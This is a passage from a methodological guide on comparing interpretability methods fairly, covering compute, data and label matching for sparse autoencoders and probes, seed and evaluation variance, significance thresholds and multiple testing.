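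Readers need to know whether the authors reimplemented a baseline or copied its published score, because each option has a weakness. A reimplementation may leave out something the method's inventors knew, so the authors should first show that it reproduces the published score. Copying the score avoids that problem, but the authors then have no control over how much tuning went into it.

If a paper leaves out the tuning budgets, a reviewer can ask for the validation score of every configuration, not just the best one. If the new method had 60 random trials and the old one had 10, the reviewer can then use Tang's formula to calculate the expected best score from 10 trials of each, without any new runs.

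## Matching compute, data and labels

Two methods can have equal tuning budgets and still use different amounts of computation, data, labelled examples or human time. A method that uses more of these may be worth having, but when it performs better, readers need to know whether the other method would have done as well with the same resources.

### Costs that can be held equal

"Compute-matched" usually means that two methods used the same number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in training. Compute is only one of several resources a method uses, and matching methods on one resource often makes them unequal on another.

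| Cost held equal | What can become unequal |
|---|---|
| Training operations | A design that is cheaper per latent gets a larger dictionary |
| Training tokens | A wider SAE gets more operations |
| Parameters or dictionary width | A design with additional steps gets more operations |
| Cost per use | One method may need much more training than the other |
| Labelled examples | An SAE also learns from hundreds of millions of unlabelled tokens |
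| Calls to a labelling model | A wider SAE gets descriptions for a smaller share of its latents |
| Human time | People get further with the tool they already know |

The last two items are easy to overlook. For the automated interpretability score, Karvonen and colleagues test 1,000 latents per SAE, which is 6% of a dictionary of 16,384 latents but only 1.5% of one of 65,536. That is enough to estimate an average, but searching the whole dictionary requires a description of every latent, which takes four times as many calls for the wider SAE. These calls hardly show up in a count of GPU hours. Chanin found that the time this test took depended mostly on how fast OpenAI's servers replied.

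A study may not have enough rater time to settle a question. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) had raters judge 342 latents. The raters did not know which SAE design each latent came from, and each rater saw the same number from both designs. At five minutes per latent, which is a guess, the judging would have taken more than 28 hours. The new design's latents scored 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 2, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. This was not enough to establish that either design was easier to interpret.

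### Counting training operations

Training a neural network takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, compute the output, and the other four compute the gradients. A dense SAE has an encoder and a decoder matrix, each with M × d parameters, where M is the number of latents and d is the length of the activation vector. For D training tokens, the cost is about

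$$C \approx 6 \times 2Md \times D$$

For Gemma-2-2B, d is 2,304. Training an SAE on 500 million tokens takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations with 16,384 latents and about 9.1 × 10¹⁷ with 65,536 latents.

This count leaves out the compute needed to run the language model that produces the activations. Suppose the model has 2 billion parameters and the SAE reads from its middle layer. Running half of the model takes two operations per token for each of a billion parameters, so 500 million tokens need about 10¹⁸ operations, more than training either SAE. Including these operations brings the totals to about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ and 1.9 × 10¹⁸, so the wide SAE takes 1.6 times as much compute as the narrow one instead of four times. If researchers train many SAEs on the same activations, they can divide the model's compute among them, and the ratio moves back towards four.

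The count also includes every latent in every calculation. Most latents in a TopK SAE are zero on any given token, and specialised code, called sparse kernels, can skip them. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) divides a training step into six main calculations. Sparse kernels greatly speed up all of them except the first, in which the encoder must compute every latent to find the largest. All six take about the same compute in the dense count, so good kernels could reduce the total to little more than a sixth.

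Skipping operations on zero weights does not always save a proportional amount of time, because hardware handles dense matrices very efficiently. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026), a paper on language models with many weights fixed at zero, therefore measures training compute both as the number of operations on nonzero weights and as the number a dense model of the same shape would need. If 90% of the weights are zero, the second figure is ten times the first. At small budgets, very sparse models improved faster on the first measure, while dense models improved faster on the second. At larger budgets, moderately sparse models did best on both measures, which makes that result more convincing than the other two.

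### SAEBench's fixed number of steps

Karvonen and colleagues trained all their SAEs on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, taking about 244,000 steps with batches of 2,048 tokens. They state that they fixed the number of steps, not the compute, so training their widest SAEs took 16 times as many operations as training their narrowest.

This is a reasonable way to compare designs at one width, though a design that needs more computation per training step still gets more compute. We can't use it to judge whether a wider dictionary is a good use of limited compute. To test that, researchers could train the 65,536-latent SAE on 125 million tokens or the 16,384-latent one on 2 billion. Either change would equalize the SAE operations but not the tokens.

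The shorter run might lose little. Karvonen and colleagues also scored TopK and ReLU SAEs with about 16,000 latents at several points during training, and many metrics had reached most of their final value by 50 million tokens. But they warn that larger dictionaries may need more training, and that a small gain in a score can reflect a large improvement in quality. The checkpoint scores may also understate how well short runs do. Karvonen and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero over the last fifth of training, which usually improves the result. A run planned for 50 million tokens would include that phase, but their checkpoints at 50 million tokens came before it.

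Evaluation can take more compute than training. Chanin's audit used about 84 hours on an H100 GPU to train its SAEs on real language models, and 500 to 650 hours to evaluate them, because he scored each SAE at many points during training. If authors use such scores to choose which version of their method to report, a fair comparison should give the baselines as much evaluation.

### Giving the baseline a wider dictionary

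Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) adjusted for unequal training compute when they compared Gated SAEs with standard ones. They run the decoder a second time to train the part of a Gated SAE that decides which latents are active, and they estimate that this adds up to 50% to the compute for each training step. They therefore gave the standard SAEs 50% more latents. The Gated SAEs still had better loss recovered at equal L0 at every model location they tested, and often needed only half as many active latents to reach the same loss recovered.

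The 50% may slightly favour the baseline. The second decoder run uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so it adds a forward calculation and a gradient for the latents but no gradient for the decoder's weights. That makes eight main calculations instead of six, an increase of a third. When it isn't clear how much compute a new method uses, it is better to err in the baseline's favour, as here.

However, a wider dictionary doesn't help on every metric. Karvonen and colleagues later found that loss recovered and the automated interpretability score generally rise with width, while absorption gets worse. If a new method beats a wider baseline on reconstruction, that is therefore strong evidence that it's better, but a win on absorption would be weak evidence because the extra width may have hurt the baseline. For absorption, it would be fairer to keep the widths equal and train the baseline for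 longer.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that total training time rose by much less than 50%, because much of that time is spent running the language model or reading saved activations from disk. Matching training time would therefore have given the baseline a smaller increase in resources.

### Equal operations or equal width

Mudide and colleagues reported both kinds of comparison. Their Switch SAE consists of several small SAEs, called experts, and a router that sends each activation to one of them. With N experts, it computes only about one Nth of its latents for each token. They trained Switch and TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small, an old language model, at L0 values from 8 to 128.

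| Held equal | TopK latents | Switch latents | Better reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per token | 24,576 | 49,152 to 196,608 | Switch |
| Dictionary width | 24,576 | 24,576 | TopK |

Both results are correct, and which one matters depends on the user's constraints. Switch is the better choice when compute is limited, but someone who wants to describe every latent would have up to eight times as many to describe. Different experts also learn similar latents, so at equal width, 5 to 10% of the Switch latents had a near copy elsewhere in the dictionary, while the TopK latents had none.

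Mudide and colleagues write that Switch SAEs can cut the operations per activation by up to 128 times, the largest number of experts they tried. This ignores the router, which is a tiny share of all the parameters but a quarter of those in use when there are 128 experts. In units of d, the TopK SAE uses 2 × 24,576 = 49,152 parameters for each token, and the Switch SAE uses

$$128 + \frac{49{,}152}{128} = 512$$

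The actual reduction in SAE training compute is therefore 96-fold, and the overall reduction is much smaller still once we count the language model. The SAEs use activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 small, which has about 7 million parameters per layer, so producing the 820 million activations took about 0.9 × 10¹⁷ operations. Training the TopK SAE took about 1.9 × 10¹⁷. Replacing it with the 128-expert Switch SAE removes nearly all of the training compute but none of the compute for producing activations, so the whole job takes about a third as many operations. The reduction would be closer to 96-fold for researchers who train many SAEs on the same activations.

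### The cost of finding the right components

Comparisons can also fix the quality of the result and measure how much compute each method needs to reach it. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) did this in *AtP* for methods that search a language model for the components behind a behaviour. The reliable way to measure a component's effect is activation patching, which replaces the component's activation with the one from a different prompt and runs the model again. This takes one forward pass per component, and a model with 70 billion parameters can have 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a 1,024-token prompt.

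Attribution patching estimates the effects of all components at once, and its edge version does the same for connections. Researchers can then check the most promising components by activation patching, starting with the highest estimate. Kramár and colleagues measure the compute needed to find the K most important components as the compute used for the estimates plus the number of checks needed to find all K. A perfect ordering would require only K checks. Unimportant components with high estimates add a few unnecessary checks, but an important component with a low estimate can add very many.

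Suppose a quick method takes the equivalent of 5 forward runs to rank a model's components, a more careful method takes 50, and checking each component in ranked order takes one more run. The quick method ranks nine of the ten most important components in its first 12 and the remaining one at position 5,000. The careful method ranks all ten in its first 15. Finding all ten takes 5,005 runs with the quick method and at most 65 with the careful one. But if nine are enough, the quick method takes at most 17 runs, fewer than the 50 the careful method needs for its ranking alone.

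The same trade-off came up with AtP\*, the paper's improved version of attribution patching. One of its two corrections, GradDrop, repeats the backward run once for each layer, leaving out that layer's gradient each time. This finds components that the ordinary estimate misses because their positive and negative effects nearly cancel. Kramár and colleagues also reduce each compute curve to one number, averaging over K on a logarithmic scale so that small and large searches count about equally. By this measure, the method looks worse with GradDrop than without it, because GradDrop adds a fixed amount of compute to every search, even though it greatly reduces the total compute needed for some complete searches. They advise readers to look at the full curves.

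Attribution patching needed much less compute than the other methods tested, and AtP\* improved on it further. This kind of comparison is unusually fair because it includes the extra compute caused by each method's mistakes. But it requires knowing the true effect of every component, which takes so much compute that the experiments mostly used single pairs of prompts.

### How many tokens an SAE needs

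If SAEs worked well with much less data, matching the number of training tokens would matter less. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four SAE designs on 5, 25 or 50 million activations from three language models and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million.

Increasing the training data for SAEs on Gemma-2-2B from 5 million to 500 million activations changed most scores only slightly. Loss recovered rose by an average of 0.005 for ReLU SAEs and 0.007 for BatchTopK SAEs. The automated interpretability score rose by 0.020 and 0.032 respectively, but most of this gain came before 50 million activations. Absorption got worse by 0.098 in ReLU SAEs.

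They then checked whether the SAEs had learned the same latents. They paired each latent in the smaller-budget SAE with one in the 500-million SAE to maximize total similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. In the table, a latent has a counterpart if both pairings give it the same partner. It counts as shared if both cosine similarities also exceed 0.7.

| Gemma-2-2B | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
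|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, counterpart | 66.6% | 80.2% | 83.5% |
| BatchTopK, shared | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| ReLU, counterpart | 76.2% | 83.1% | 85.3% |
| ReLU, shared | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |

Finding a latent's counterpart in another SAE means little unless the two are highly similar. In one pair on which the encoder and decoder agreed, the latent from the SAE trained on 5 million activations responded to medical words, while its partner from the SAE trained on 500 million responded to mathematics and code. So 50 million activations may be enough to compare how well two designs reconstruct activations, but a paper that makes claims about particular latents needs more data, or at least a check that the latents reappear in another run.

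These percentages need a reference point because the 500-million SAE is only one run. Paulo and Belrose had earlier found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts learn substantially different latents. The right comparison for the 28.9% is therefore the share of latents that two 500-million runs have in common, which may be far below 100%.

It is also unclear whether the study varied only the data. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of optimization steps fixed and used each selected activation once. These can't both be true with their batch size of 2,048, because 5 million activations fill about 2,400 batches and 500 million fill about 244,000. If the smaller budgets also meant fewer steps, the results show the combined effect of less data and less training. That is useful for deciding how long to train an SAE, but it doesn't show that fresh data is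 better than repeated data.

Another of their experiments shows that methods with equal token budgets can require different amounts of compute. They compared random sampling of activations with farthest-point sampling, which picks activations unlike those it has already picked. At equal token budgets, farthest-point sampling gave a higher automated interpretability score in 79% of comparisons, though usually worse reconstruction. But to pick 5 million activations this way from 500 million, researchers have to run the language model on all 500 million tokens, whereas they could get 5 million random ones by running it on only 5 million.

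### One-off and per-concept costs

Comparing an SAE with a probe is harder, because they incur their costs at different times. Researchers train an SAE once and can use it for many concepts, while each new probe needs its own labelled examples. Let T be the one-off cost of training the SAE and describing its latents, s the cost of each concept after that, and p the cost of a probe for one concept. The SAE becomes cheaper once the number of concepts passes

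$$n^* = \frac{T}{p - s}$$

If s is at least as large as p, the SAE never becomes cheaper.

In an invented example, a probe needs 1,000 labelled texts at 10 cents each, so p is $100. The SAE costs $4,500 to train and describe, so T is $4,500. For each concept, the user searches the descriptions and checks the best latent on 100 labelled texts, so s is $10. The SAE then breaks even at 50 concepts. If the user needs 600 labelled texts per concept to find the right latents, the SAE breaks even at 113 concepts. If the user needs 1,000, it never breaks even. With a free public SAE that already has descriptions, T is zero, and the SAE is cheaper from the first concept as long as s is below p.

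The result depends mostly on how many labels the SAE saves, which standard tests don't measure. In SAEBench, sparse probing uses 4,000 labelled training texts per concept to choose latents and train the probe on them, and RAVEL uses 7,000 training examples to choose which latents to edit. A probe on raw activations could use the same labels. When Kantamneni and colleagues cut the number of labels, SAE probes still had no overall advantage. If SAEs save labels, it is probably because people can search descriptions of the latents. The calculation also assumes that both methods work equally well, because using fewer resources isn't a saving if the detector misses more cases.

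There is also no saving in compute when both methods use the same labelled texts, because the language model has to process them in both cases. Processing 4,000 texts of 128 tokens with the half-model from the earlier example takes about 10¹⁵ operations. Training the narrow SAE, including computing its activations, takes as much compute as processing that many texts for each of 1,200 concepts.

Finding the right latents can take a lot of compute. In *ESSI*, Baker (2026) counted the operations that five methods need to find the latents for a named object in an SAE for an image generator. SAeUron, which generates and scores many images for each object, needs the most, at 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations. This is slightly more than it takes to train the 16,384-latent SAE in the earlier example. Baker's own method, ESSI, trains small classifiers on saved activations instead and needs 2.8 × 10¹³ operations,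 about 9,000 times fewer than SAeUron.

ESSI did not achieve its best results with those resources, though. The removal score in the table averages how often an object disappears from images that should contain it and how often other objects still appear in the remaining images.

| Method | Operations per object | Removal score |
|---|---|---|
| ESSI, automatic strength | 2.8 × 10¹³ | 0.833 |
| ESSI, strength chosen by search | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ | 0.911 |
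| SAeUron, strength chosen by search | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 0.960 |

ESSI reaches 0.911 only by searching over edit strengths, which takes about 1,000 times as much compute as finding the latents. The search cuts ESSI's compute advantage over SAeUron to a factor of eight, and SAeUron still removes objects better. ESSI's best score for inserting objects, the highest of any method, also relies on the search. An older method, adaptive thresholding, uses as much compute as ESSI and scores 0.830 when the strength is set automatically, so most of the reduction in compute was possible without the new method. Baker used SAEs that others had trained and didn't count the compute used to train them. This doesn't affect the comparison, since every method in it started from a trained SAE, but it would matter in a comparison with methods that don't need one.

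After training, a method still needs compute for every token it processes. A linear probe on activations of length 2,304 takes about 4,600 operations per token, while the encoder of a 16,384-latent SAE takes about 75 million. Users of a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE can avoid most of this by computing only the latents they need, but a TopK SAE has to compute all of them to find the largest. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) introduces ConSDL, which finds the active latents for each input by an iterative search instead of a single encoder pass. It takes more compute than ordinary SAEs both to train and to use, but its dictionaries are much more consistent across random seeds. Using the dictionary for more concepts reduces the training compute per concept, but each additional token still adds to the compute needed to use it.

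### Whether to charge a method for its training

The main argument for counting all of a new method's training compute is that someone has to do the training. Public SAEs exist for only some models and layers, and a developer who trains a new model may need to train new SAEs for it. Published runs also omit some of the compute; Chanin estimates that his whole project used two to three times as much as the runs he lists. Ignoring this compute favours the new method if the baseline could have used the same resources for more labels or tuning.

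However, counting the full training compute in every paper that uses a public SAE would count the same training run many times. Someone who already has the SAE can't get that compute back by choosing a probe. Counting all of it also makes little sense when the aim is to discover unexpected concepts, since there may be no probe to compare the SAE with.

Which resources to count therefore depends on the reader's decision. A reader choosing a tool for a model that already has good SAEs needs to know the compute, data and labels required for each additional concept and each use. A reader working with a new model also needs to know the resources required for training and the number of concepts to divide them by. Authors can serve both readers by reporting one-off and recurring requirements separately. An evaluation of a new SAE design should count everything used by both the design and its rivals,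 including the compute for producing activations if one of them needs more, because nobody has trained the new design before and its main rivals are other SAEs, which also need training.

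## Random variation and the smallest difference worth believing

Even with equal resources, two equally good methods will rarely get the same score. Researchers start training from random weights, and they often pick test examples and latents at random. If they repeated the work, the scores would change a little, possibly enough to turn a small gain into a small loss. Readers need to know how large a gain must be before chance is no longer a good explanation.

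### Four sources of variation

| Source | What changes between repeats | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reseed noise | Random choices in the evaluation, such as which latents it scores | The trained SAE and the test datasets |
| Training-seed variation | The random starting weights | The method, settings and training data |
| Variation between checkpoints | The point in training at which researchers take the score | The training run |
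| Sampling of concepts or prompts | The concepts, datasets or prompts in the test | The trained SAE |

An error bar usually covers only one of these. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) report in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* that when machine learning researchers repeat their training runs, they mostly change only the starting weights. When they test a finished language model, the error bar, if there is one, usually reflects the choice of test questions. Since 2024, NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, has told authors in its checklist to state which factors their error bars capture (Recht 2025, *standard error of what now*).

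Bouthillier and colleagues measured several sources of variation separately on five ordinary machine learning tasks, retraining 200 times for each source. Changing the sample of training data had the largest effect, and changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance. The proportions may differ for SAEs, but an error bar computed from a few sets of starting weights can leave out most of the variation.

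### Evaluating one SAE five times

Chanin measured reseed noise by running six evaluations five times each on one public SAE for Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 latents. The SAE never changed, so all the variation came from the evaluations. The last column shows how far apart two single scores must be for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
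| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

To derive the threshold, suppose two SAEs are equally good and each score has a standard deviation of σ. The variances add, so the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of √2 σ. If we knew σ exactly, 95% of differences would be smaller than 1.96 × √2 σ, or about 2.77σ. But Chanin has only an estimate, s, from five runs, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times as large. Student's t distribution allows for this uncertainty by replacing 1.96 with 2.776, the value for five runs:

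$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2}\, s \approx 3.93\, s$$

For sparse probing with one latent, the threshold is 3.93 × 0.009, or about 0.035. A rise from 0.72 to 0.74 on this metric, with one evaluation of each SAE, therefore does not show an improvement, because two evaluations of the same SAE would differ by at least that much about one time in five.

The threshold also depends on the SAE. Chanin repeated the measurement on three other SAEs and found standard deviations of 0.004, 0.006 and 0.003 for the same metric, which give thresholds of about 0.016, 0.024 and 0.012. The rise of 0.02 would exceed two of them. Chance could explain much of this spread because each estimate comes from only five runs, but authors should still measure the noise on their own SAEs.

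RAVEL's score has a standard deviation of only 0.001, but it is the average of two parts with standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. If their errors were independent, the average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013, so the errors must almost cancel. Apparently, when the evaluation picks edits that change the intended attribute more often, those edits also disturb the other attributes more often. A paper that reports only how often the intended change succeeds would need a gain of 0.075 for the difference to be worth believing.

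A result that varies little between random seeds may not hold for other concepts. Every run of sae-probes uses the same 113 datasets, so its small standard deviation across seeds doesn't measure how much the score would change with different datasets.

### Training each method again

Chanin's threshold is too lenient for comparing two training methods, because it only tests whether one trained SAE scores higher than another. Training both SAEs again would give different scores, and repeatedly evaluating the original SAEs can't measure how much scores vary between training runs.

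In an invented example, the reseed noise has a standard deviation of 0.009 and training adds variation of 0.012. Together they give

$$\sqrt{0.009^2 + 0.012^2} = 0.015$$

and the threshold for one run of each method rises from 0.035 to 0.059. Averaging over several training runs lowers it. With S runs of each method, Chanin's formula is

$$|\Delta|_S^* = t_{0.025,\,2S-2} \times s\sqrt{2/S}$$

This gives 2.27 s for three runs and 1.46 s for five, or 0.034 and 0.022 in the example. (The paper states 1.6 s and 1.0 s, which don't follow from its formula.)

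To see how much training matters in practice, Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, each from three random seeds. The variants differed only in how many smaller groups of latents, from one to four, had to reconstruct the activation on their own at each training step. He scored every run at nine checkpoints on 34 metrics and split the variance of each metric into differences between variants, between training seeds, and between checkpoints. For sparse probing with one latent, the variant accounted for 5% of the variance, the checkpoint for 24%, and the training seed for 71%.

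Only seven of the 34 metrics had a variant share above 20%, Chanin's threshold for clearly separating the variants. They were RAVEL, sae-probes with one and with five latents, and four basic metrics. Three of the basic metrics, including explained variance, measure reconstruction in similar ways, and the fourth is the share of latents that are ever active.

Chanin calculates that pure noise would produce a share above 20% less than once in a thousand times. But this treats the nine checkpoints as independent, and a lucky starting point can raise the scores at all of them. A standard analysis of variance instead compares the variants with the training runs:

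$$F = \frac{3\,V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{seed}}}$$

With four variants and three seeds, F must exceed 4.07 to be significant at the 5% level. RAVEL fails, with an F below 3, and the other six pass easily. Three metrics that Chanin's definition leaves out also pass: TPP with two latents, TPP with 500, and a measure of how much the language model's predictions change when it runs on the reconstruction. The automated interpretability score passes narrowly. By this test, about ten metrics separate the variants. However, a consistent difference is useful only if the metric measures quality, which is doubtful for TPP.

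On nine of the 34 metrics, including SCR and TPP with their standard ten latents, a different variant won with each of the three training seeds. If every winner were random, this would happen 3/8 of the time, or on about 13 metrics. On another nine metrics, the same variant won with all three seeds, compared with about two expected by chance. Some metrics can therefore identify a consistent winner among similar SAEs, but an author who trains each variant once can't tell whether a result came from one of those metrics.

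Chanin also found that the metrics ranked the same SAEs differently. The average rank correlation between pairs of metrics was 0.44 for four very different SAEs (BatchTopK and Matryoshka, each at two levels of sparsity). For the four similar Matryoshka variants it was 0.08, hardly better than chance, and the correlation between sparse probing with one latent and with ten was −0.4. Rankings of four items are crude, but an author who tests a small change to an SAE on many metrics will probably find one that shows an improvement.

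Authors can also get a better score by chance when they choose a checkpoint. Among the four very different SAEs, reconstruction error varied 14 times as much between SAEs as between checkpoints of the same SAE. For the automated interpretability score, the ratio was only 1.8. Authors should therefore decide which checkpoint to use before they see the scores.

### Latents that do not reappear

Retraining an SAE may change many of its latents while leaving its average scores nearly the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and by decoder direction gave it the same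 partner in the other SAE, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Ghosh and colleagues later used the same criterion.

By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. With 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30%. With seven more SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE still had no match in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, and wider dictionaries reduced it. ReLU SAEs overlapped more than TopK SAEs, so the amount of overlap depends partly on the SAE's design.

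The unmatched latents weren't all meaningless. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The closest latent available to pair with it in the other SAE responded to word fragments, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found more agreement in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, and the average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Their dictionaries were half as wide, and they required a match only between decoder directions, so the two results don't contradict each other. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones were active less often and mattered much less for reconstruction, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate. As a group, the unstable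 latents covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so different SAEs may be dividing the same information in different ways.

Papers often support a new method by presenting an interesting latent that it found and the baseline missed, but these results weaken that evidence. If two runs of the same method share only 42% of their latents, a second run of the new method might miss that latent too. Authors should check how often the latent appears across several runs of each method. For whole dictionaries, Barez and colleagues propose reporting the average similarity over all pairs of runs.

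### Circuits from resampled prompts

Circuit discovery often involves no training, but the result still depends on the prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this with a version of edge attribution patching on three tasks and three small language models. They used the bootstrap, which imitates a new sample by drawing examples at random from the old one, with some appearing several times and others not at all. They made 100 such datasets, found a circuit from each, and measured the overlap between every pair of circuits with the Jaccard index:

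$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

This is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The average was 0.561, and at that average two circuits with 100 connections each would share about 72 of them.

One cause is that a connection's importance varies from prompt to prompt. When Méloux and colleagues measured each connection's effect exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation was often about half the mean. With the faster estimates from edge attribution patching, it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over many prompts removes much of this noise, but a circuit includes only the connections that pass a cut-off, so a tiny change in score can add or remove one.

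New prompts from the same generators gave a higher overlap of 0.790. This is surprising, since a bootstrap sample reuses the original prompts. It may be partly because a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts, so it has less information. Many of the bootstrap circuits were also poor, disagreeing with the full model on 44% of prompts on average, and better circuits might vary less.

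Changing the settings could matter even more than changing the prompts. On a task where Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has to name a year later than the one in the prompt, two versions of the method found circuits with 10 and 28 connections. The circuits shared only three connections, yet they disagreed with the full model on 20% and 19% of prompts. Similar faithfulness scores are therefore weak evidence that two methods have found the same mechanism.

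Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under the bootstrap is at least 0.8. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead looks for circuits with a guarantee against limited changes to the dataset.

Null controls also need to be repeated. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) compared disabling selected attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) with disabling random ones. In Pythia-1B, the random control's result was 36% with the one seed originally reported, but averaged 8% over eight other seeds. In another model, OLMo 1B, the original seed was typical.

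### Comparing methods on the same concepts

Some concepts are easy for every method and others are hard for all of them. If two papers test different concepts, this variation can hide a real difference between their methods. Testing both methods on the same concepts and analysing the difference on each one removes much of it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the average difference:

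$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\rho\, SE_A\, SE_B}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the two methods' scores across concepts. Suppose two SAEs differ by 0.012 in average accuracy on 113 datasets, and the accuracy of each has a standard deviation of 0.15 across datasets. Each average has a standard error of 0.014. If we ignore the pairing, the difference has a standard error of 0.020, so 0.012 could easily be chance. If ρ is 0.95, the paired standard error is 0.0045, and 0.012 is a clear difference on concepts of this kind. Pairing requires no new experiments, only each SAE's score on each dataset.

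The bootstrap also gives a confidence interval, but without a formula. Researchers draw 113 datasets with replacement, average their paired differences, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these averages is the confidence interval. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average, but it is useful for summaries whose uncertainty has no convenient formula, such as the area under a trade-off curve.

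Both calculations assume that the concepts are independent. In one reading test in Miller's paper, 9,622 questions concerned only 588 passages, and accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. Prompts written from the same template are not independent either, so researchers should resample whole templates instead of single prompts. The 1,000 latents in an automated interpretability score all come from one training run, so their average can have a tiny standard error that doesn't measure variation between training seeds. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, handles paired and grouped results from common test programs for language models.

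### Testing many metrics

A paper that reports many metrics has many chances to win by luck. If each of eight independent tests has a 5% chance of a false win, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^8 \approx 0.34$$

With 34 tests, each with a 5% chance of a false win, the chance of at least one would be 83%. The usual two-sided test splits its 5% between false wins and false losses, so with eight metrics the chance of at least one false win is about 18%, which is still far too high for a claim in an abstract. Correlation between metrics usually lowers these figures, but the metrics Chanin tested on similar SAEs hardly agreed.

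The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. It works even when the metrics are correlated. For eight metrics and one evaluation of each SAE, it raises the threshold from 3.93 to about 7.4 standard deviations, or from 0.035 to 0.067 for sparse probing with one latent. The increase is large because five runs give a poor estimate of the noise. Holm's method is less strict but protects equally well against false positives. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by eight, the next with 5% divided by seven, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. Authors can also avoid the correction by naming one main metric before they see any results and treating the others as exploratory.

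### When training seeds are too expensive

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the gain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d between methods whose scores have a standard deviation of σ, researchers need roughly

$$n \approx 16\,\frac{\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

training runs of each. With the invented σ of 0.015, a gain of 0.02 would take about nine runs per method, and a gain of 0.05 would take two or three. Many groups can't afford nine runs of a large SAE.

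They can get more out of a few runs by changing several things at once. If k runs share some random choice, such as the same sample of training data, their results are correlated, and Bouthillier and colleagues show that the variance of the average is

$$\frac{V}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V$$

where V is the variance of one run and ρ is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, even 100 runs are worth only about two independent ones. In their experiments, changing only the starting weights was worth two fully independent runs at best, however many times they repeated it. They did much better by also changing the data sample and the order of the examples, while tuning only once. For 100 runs this took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when they tuned every run separately. Someone who can afford three runs should therefore change the starting weights, training data and evaluation seed in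 each, but give both methods the same data in each pair of runs.

Another option is to measure training-seed variation on smaller SAEs or shorter runs and use it as a rough threshold for the full-size comparison. The variation may change with size, so a gain that barely exceeds the threshold would still be doubtful.

Sometimes a study could train more seeds without using more compute overall. Chanin trained his four very different SAEs only once each because each run took about 12 GPU-hours. Two more runs of each would have added about 96 GPU-hours, less than a fifth of the time he spent evaluating checkpoints. He could have freed that time by evaluating fewer checkpoints.

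Authors who can train each method only once should at least evaluate each SAE several times and report the paired differences. If the gain persists across those evaluations, they can say that one trained SAE scored higher than the other on this test, but not that its training method is better.

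## Breadth across layers, models and datasets

Repeated training runs can show that a gain is real at one layer of one language model, on one set of tests, but most papers claim more than that. To find out whether the gain holds elsewhere, researchers have to repeat the comparison with other layers, models or datasets, each of which tests something different.

### What each kind of breadth tests

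Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model by its architecture, starting weights and training data. Testing a method on models that differ only in their starting weights shows whether a result was an accident of one training run, and testing it on several sizes from one family shows whether the result depends on scale. Models from different families differ in almost everything, so a result that holds across them is the best support for a general claim, but if it holds in only some of them, it is hard to tell why.

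Testing a method on more layers shows whether the result depends on where researchers apply it in the model. Testing it on more datasets shows whether the gain is limited to certain concepts or kinds of text.

Some parts of a finding are also more likely than others to carry over to other models. Trott looked for attention heads that attend to the previous token in nine training runs of each of four small Pythia models. These heads appeared after roughly 2 billion training tokens in all four sizes, but their positions varied much more than their timing. A claim that a method works at layer 12 is therefore less likely to hold in another model than a claim about what the method finds.

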